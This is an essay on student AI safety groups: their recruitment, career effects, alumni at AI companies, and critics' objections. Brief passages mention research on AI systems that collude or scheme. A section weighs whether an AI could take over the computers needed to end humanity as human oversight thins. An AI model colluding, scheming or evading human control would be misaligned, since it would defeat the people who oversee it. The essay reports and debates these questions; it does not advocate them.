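Both surveys are seriously biased in the groups' favour, because the foundation mostly asked people who had ended up in the field or were likely to. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2020 survey, which about 200 people took by invitation, consisted mainly of success stories. It wouldn't include students who completed eight weeks of readings and then went into banking, or those whom the organizers put off for good. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. In 2023 the foundation found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of recruitment, and respondents knew that the foundation was running the survey. The 2020 results also mostly describe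 influences from 2015 to 2018, before groups like SAIA existed. They are evidence about EA clubs, especially those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, which together received 40% to 55% of the credit given to groups of any kind.

Adam Kaufman, now at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, told Bergal that he had known from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there and met his future boss at a retreat. He thought he would have been "more depressed and confused" without the club. Gabriel Wu, another Harvard student, recalled older members pressing him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer, who was in Oxford's EA group, guessed that being around people already thinking about AI safety had made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

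Bergal picked these people because they had done well, so their cases can't show how often a group has such an effect. But they do suggest that a group can both attract people who are already interested and change what they do. Kaufman was already worried about AI, and the club still seems to have changed what he did about it. For Brewer, the effect was six months, which is real but much smaller than a whole career. SAIA's current mission, to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers" in the field, fits her case better than Mukobi's original hope of reaching people who had never heard of the field.

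In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had gathered more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, publicly asked someone to find out how many would have entered the field on their own. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody seemed to have done so more than two years later. Kairos has since traced about 80 people from its programmes into full-time jobs at AI safety organizations. It believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, partly because many had taken part in no other programme. That rules out other programmes as the cause for those people, but they might still have entered the field without Kairos.

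The Georgia Tech group could learn more about its programme's effect by following up with rejected applicants than by surveying alumni again. It turned away 164 applicants in autumn 2025, and its organizers say that selection was noisy and that they missed several great people for lack of space. They could ask the best of those rejected what they are doing now and compare them with the people who only just got in. The comparison would be imperfect, since some of those rejected will have joined another programme, but it would take little more than a few emails.

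### MIT, Harvard and the AI companies

Other campuses in Tiku's article have kept much of Mukobi's structure. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week reading group for autumn 2026 with about ten people in each section, two facilitators and a free dinner. There is no homework, which avoids Georgia Tech's trouble with unread readings. People who have completed the course can apply for membership, which includes an office they can use at any hour and free computing power. The group counts more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni, MIT AI Alignment reports on its home page. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* asked its spring 2026 participants to know the basics of machine learning before they started, so it was not for complete beginners. (AISST is the AI Safety Student Team, the current name of Harvard's group.)

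The two groups also run joint retreats, which draw students from other universities. CAIAC, Columbia's group, took part in April 2025, when the speakers included two professors and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood. A Carnegie Mellon student, edwardf8, described the March 2026 retreat in *Are we cooked?*. Beforehand, the student was "very anti-company" and thought that nobody should drop out of university over AI. At the retreat, an Anthropic employee had the audience write down their probabilities of a catastrophe that killed more than a billion people. By the first night, the student had begun to think that working at OpenAI might be all right for someone with good intentions. The student left still in favour of regulation and still planning on graduate school, but less sure that an academic career would have enough impact. This is only one person's account, but it shows that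 a weekend among believers can strongly influence a student, who may still argue with them.

Quite a few members go to AI companies. MIT's group lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its members' and alumni's employers, along with METR, Redwood and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Georgia Tech's group has placed people at Anthropic, RAND, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Wu, who went on to direct Harvard's group, is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. Neither group's list gives the number of people at each employer, so the lists don't show what share of graduates join AI companies.

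Mukobi had considered the risk that SAIA would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. He argued that even if it produced one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher, the world would still benefit, because far more people already worked on capabilities. If there were 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, ten more of each would increase the number of safety researchers by 10% and the number of capabilities researchers by about 1%.

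A commenter on Kairos's 2026 funding announcement argued that student groups could speed up AI companies by training safety researchers. If the companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to keep up their pace, and high salaries attract plenty of applicants for capabilities work, then a shortage of safety researchers would be what slows them down. Mukobi's arithmetic works only if the two kinds of research are mostly separate, which is doubtful inside a company that needs its models to behave well enough to sell. The commenter wanted a robust programme to encourage people to leave their jobs if they were making matters worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing that.

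## What critics object to, and the replies

### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked." Gebru works in AI ethics, a field that concentrates on the harm AI does now. The article reported that, according to AI ethicists, the movement had drawn attention away from harms such as racist algorithms that determine who gets a mortgage and AI models that scrape artists' work without paying for it. As Roytburg and Miller put the argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe is lost to the people AI already harms, many of them in marginalized communities.

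Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Tiku that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that both these harms and the catastrophic risks come from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. The foundation concentrated on the theoretical risks because others were neglecting them as speculative, just as it had worked on pandemics before the coronavirus. On the EA Forum, his colleague Aaron Gertler drew a comparison with climate change, where people don't treat concern about a large rise in sea level as a distraction from today's bad weather. He thought some of the same guardrails might work for both near and distant AI harms.

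Levine's answer fits only one of the article's two examples. A bank presumably doesn't want its mortgage model to discriminate by race, so a racist model is a malfunction. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them gets the model it wanted, and most AI surveillance also does what its designers intend. Alignment doesn't help when the designers' goals are the problem. Gertler's comparison is also slightly too favorable to his side, because cutting emissions helps with both storms and sea-level rise, while paying artists would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence.

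Researchers can roughly measure how much the two fields share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, most of which they collected from the websites of labs and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk. They highlighted seven kinds that both fields study, including opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields' interests differ even on these shared risks. Ethics researchers want explanations that someone can act on after an automated decision, whereas safety researchers want to look inside a model to monitor and control it.

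Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics papers paid much attention to algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, or people's inability to appeal a machine's decision. Only the safety papers dealt much with AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other, or with outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals. Levine and Gertler are right that the fields have a lot in common, but someone who cares about workplace algorithms won't get much help from AI safety research. The overlap may also be smaller than it looks, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where AI safety researchers do a lot of their arguing.

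### Attention, money and talent

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

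The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This looked like distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, people who had read them rated that impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

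This is good evidence against the simplest version of Gebru's complaint, that a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that extinction warnings haven't mobilized the public much. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported the view that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, which would make extinction a rather weak distraction.

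Legislatures, however, have to prioritize some bills over others, even if a person can rate every danger ten out of ten. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety movement, made this point on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said that policymakers have limited time, and that the fear of someone using AI to build a bioweapon had taken energy away from more ordinary regulation. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a similar complaint to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. He said longtermist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships and asked how much attention that took from other issues. Neither of them measured the effect, and an online survey using five headlines can't measure it either.

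Hoes and Gilardi didn't test competition for money or talent. Whether there is competition for money depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation also funds work on global health and animal welfare, so a dollar it moved into AI safety probably came from those causes and not from AI ethics. Public money is a better example for Ahmed, who says the movement helped create grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, which could have spent its share on other computer science.

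The objection about talent is harder to assess, since a student can only have one career at a time. But Mukobi, the only student Tiku followed, came from animal welfare, and the article doesn't mention anyone who gave up work on biased algorithms to join an AI safety club.

The publication record doesn't suggest that AI safety is driving out AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords and counted 2,959 purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 on both. The yearly total more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition, and "safety" in their count includes technical work on robustness that has little to do with extinction.

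### Research without peer review

Paul Edwards called the writing on the movement's online forums "really readable", but in the text that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, he complained of an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". In ordinary peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists who may have no sympathy with it. Forum comments can be just as searching, but commenters choose themselves, and people who think the whole subject is silly mostly don't comment.

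Ahmed had been studying the AI safety community with four colleagues at Princeton. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, came out in the journal First Monday in 2024. Tiku quoted Ahmed as an outside expert in 2023, but Ahmed later told Overthink that the research had partly inspired the Post's reporting on campus groups. Ahmed's view therefore does not count as independent confirmation of Tiku's.

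The team started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, to find out who did AI safety work. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. These people had read the same few books. The team then analysed four practices: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

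In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student later builds language models at a tech company and spends evenings reading safety papers on those forums. With enough such people in companies, universities and policy organizations, the community's ideas reach people who have never visited a forum. Money alone was sometimes enough to involve people. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and thought of the money as just another grant.

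All this is a fair description, but much of it would also describe economics. Most disciplines have a canon, a job market and a habit of hiring their own graduates. The First Monday paper deliberately leaves the AI ethics community aside, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller did compare them. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, while the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Without the 200 best-connected authors, the ethicists came out slightly more insular, at 82.4% to 80.2%. (Their data come from conference papers, so they miss the people Edwards had in mind, who publish only on forums.)

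The First Monday paper also went through an unusual review. It appeared in a special issue edited by Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published. The contributors reviewed one another's work in what Metcalf called a "supportive" process, which also drew on earlier outside reviews. He explained that reviewers in computing tend to resist criticism of their community. He may well be right, but AI safety researchers could say something similar about universities, which for years dismissed alignment as a fringe subject.

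Some of the more damaging criticism comes from inside the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes partners in a few cities. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the piece is harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, ignore mainstream conferences and so keep rediscovering old methods. Other researchers warned that studies of "scheming" AI could repeat the failures of ape-language research 50 years ago. Worried people tend to see signs of what worries them, and a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers.

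Defenders mainly argue that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Forums also host detailed, good-faith discussions that start within days and that anyone can read. Machine-learning researchers in general, not just those in AI safety, post their papers online before review, and most people have already seen the major ones on Twitter by the time a conference meets. Peer review in the field is also in poor shape, and some overworked referees hand the job to ChatGPT.

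These are good reasons to publish before review, but not to skip review. A researcher can post a paper today and submit it to a conference next month, so the three-month wait matters very little. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't submit. One of the three usual answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which is almost exactly Edwards's complaint. Another was that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.

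In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. The study was also a pilot in which one person read all ten papers, with no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously, which is some evidence against the view that the field thinks itself above criticism.

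The lack of outside criticism matters most for students, and some recruiters worry about it too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post, describes newcomers who are confused by the case for AI risk and "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". It points out that people with wrong beliefs about a problem will work on useless solutions, so even a recruiter who cares only about results should want recruits who argue back.

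### A hypothetical danger and a new religion

Critics told Tiku that claims about existential risk can sound closer to religion than research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, recalled that academics used to view the field with the suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Mukobi's email to Stanford students resembles a religious appeal in that it contrasted a world without disease or poverty with extinction. Ahmed wondered what people who expect utopia or disaster within three to five years will say when the time is up, and wanted the movement's leaders to say publicly what the world stands to lose if they are wrong.

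Ahmed also found most of the people in the interviews very earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Mukobi told Tiku that he understood why some people thought the movement cultish. Neither its members' sincerity nor its resemblance to a religion shows whether its claims are true. A belief is religious in the bad sense when no evidence could change it. Climate campaigners also have sacred texts, large gatherings and warnings about the end of the world, and Edwards, who served on the United Nations' climate panel, knows that the warming is real.

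In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price replies to the charge that the danger is "purely hypothetical". He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers were right to want the launch delayed, even though nobody had large statistical trials of its seals in the cold. Price suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

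The 5% estimate is the weak point because it is an opinion, and Price concedes that major figures in AI disagree about the danger. Price replies that people who have to make a decision must use the rough estimates they have, and that doing nothing is also a decision. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the risk shouldn't be ignored just because it is hypothetical. But it doesn't establish how many students should work on AI safety or what they should do. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. It argues for paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into society, because speculation gets in the way of regulating existing harms.

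### Are humans still in the loop?

Edwards made a prediction that others can check, which is unusual in this argument. When Tiku asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards said, "Not happening," because there were too many humans in the loop, and there would be for 20 or 30 years. His prediction therefore runs until sometime between 2043 and 2053.

A little over three years later, AI can do much more without help. METR tracks the length of the tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model at about an hour and found that the figure had been doubling about every seven months. Later models have gone well past an hour. Even at the 2025 pace, three doublings would bring the figure to eight hours, a full working day, by the end of 2026. (METR is itself part of the close network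 that Transformer described, and has hired from Coefficient Giving.)

Somebody usually still chooses the task and decides what to do with the result, though. But Edwards treated human involvement as a fixed feature of the world for another 20 or 30 years, which now looks far too confident. Keeping people involved looks more like a choice that companies make task by task, and one that gets more expensive as the machines get faster.

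His conclusion is better supported than his timetable. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a tester can check. A model that succeeds half the time would complete five such tasks in a row only about once in 32 attempts, unless it could spot its mistakes and try again. Taking over the world's computers would also mean beating people who were trying to stop it. And being able to work alone for a long time doesn't give a model a reason to hurt anyone, or the means to kill everyone. The growth in what AI can do alone weakens one argument against extinction from AI, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

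### Andreessen's objection

The article gives only one sentence to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and AI enthusiast. He and other boosters say that hyping fears about AI will impede the technology's progress. He and Gebru agree only in disliking the movement. Ahmed told Overthink that Gebru would say even people who want to halt AI are creating hype, because they tell everyone how powerful it is. The two objections conflict, because talk of doom can't do much to hold AI back if it helps to sell it.

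Progress since 2023 gives Andreessen little support. METR's figures suggest that frightened students haven't stopped the technology, although it might have moved even faster without the warnings. The better version of his argument is that delay can do harm. If AI can speed up the discovery of a drug, a year's pause harms the patients who needed the drug that year.

One reply comes from Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the AI safety movement before turning against it. Torres told Hendrix that working out in advance how a technology could go wrong is a crucial step toward getting the most out of it. Burrell pointed out that governments license and regulate cars, and that companies often decide not to build things because they wouldn't make money. Price's principle applies here too, since a delay postpones the benefits of AI while extinction would eliminate them. But this justifies a delay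 only if the delay makes extinction less likely. Andreessen is right that a scare does only harm if it holds up a useful medical tool without reducing the risk.
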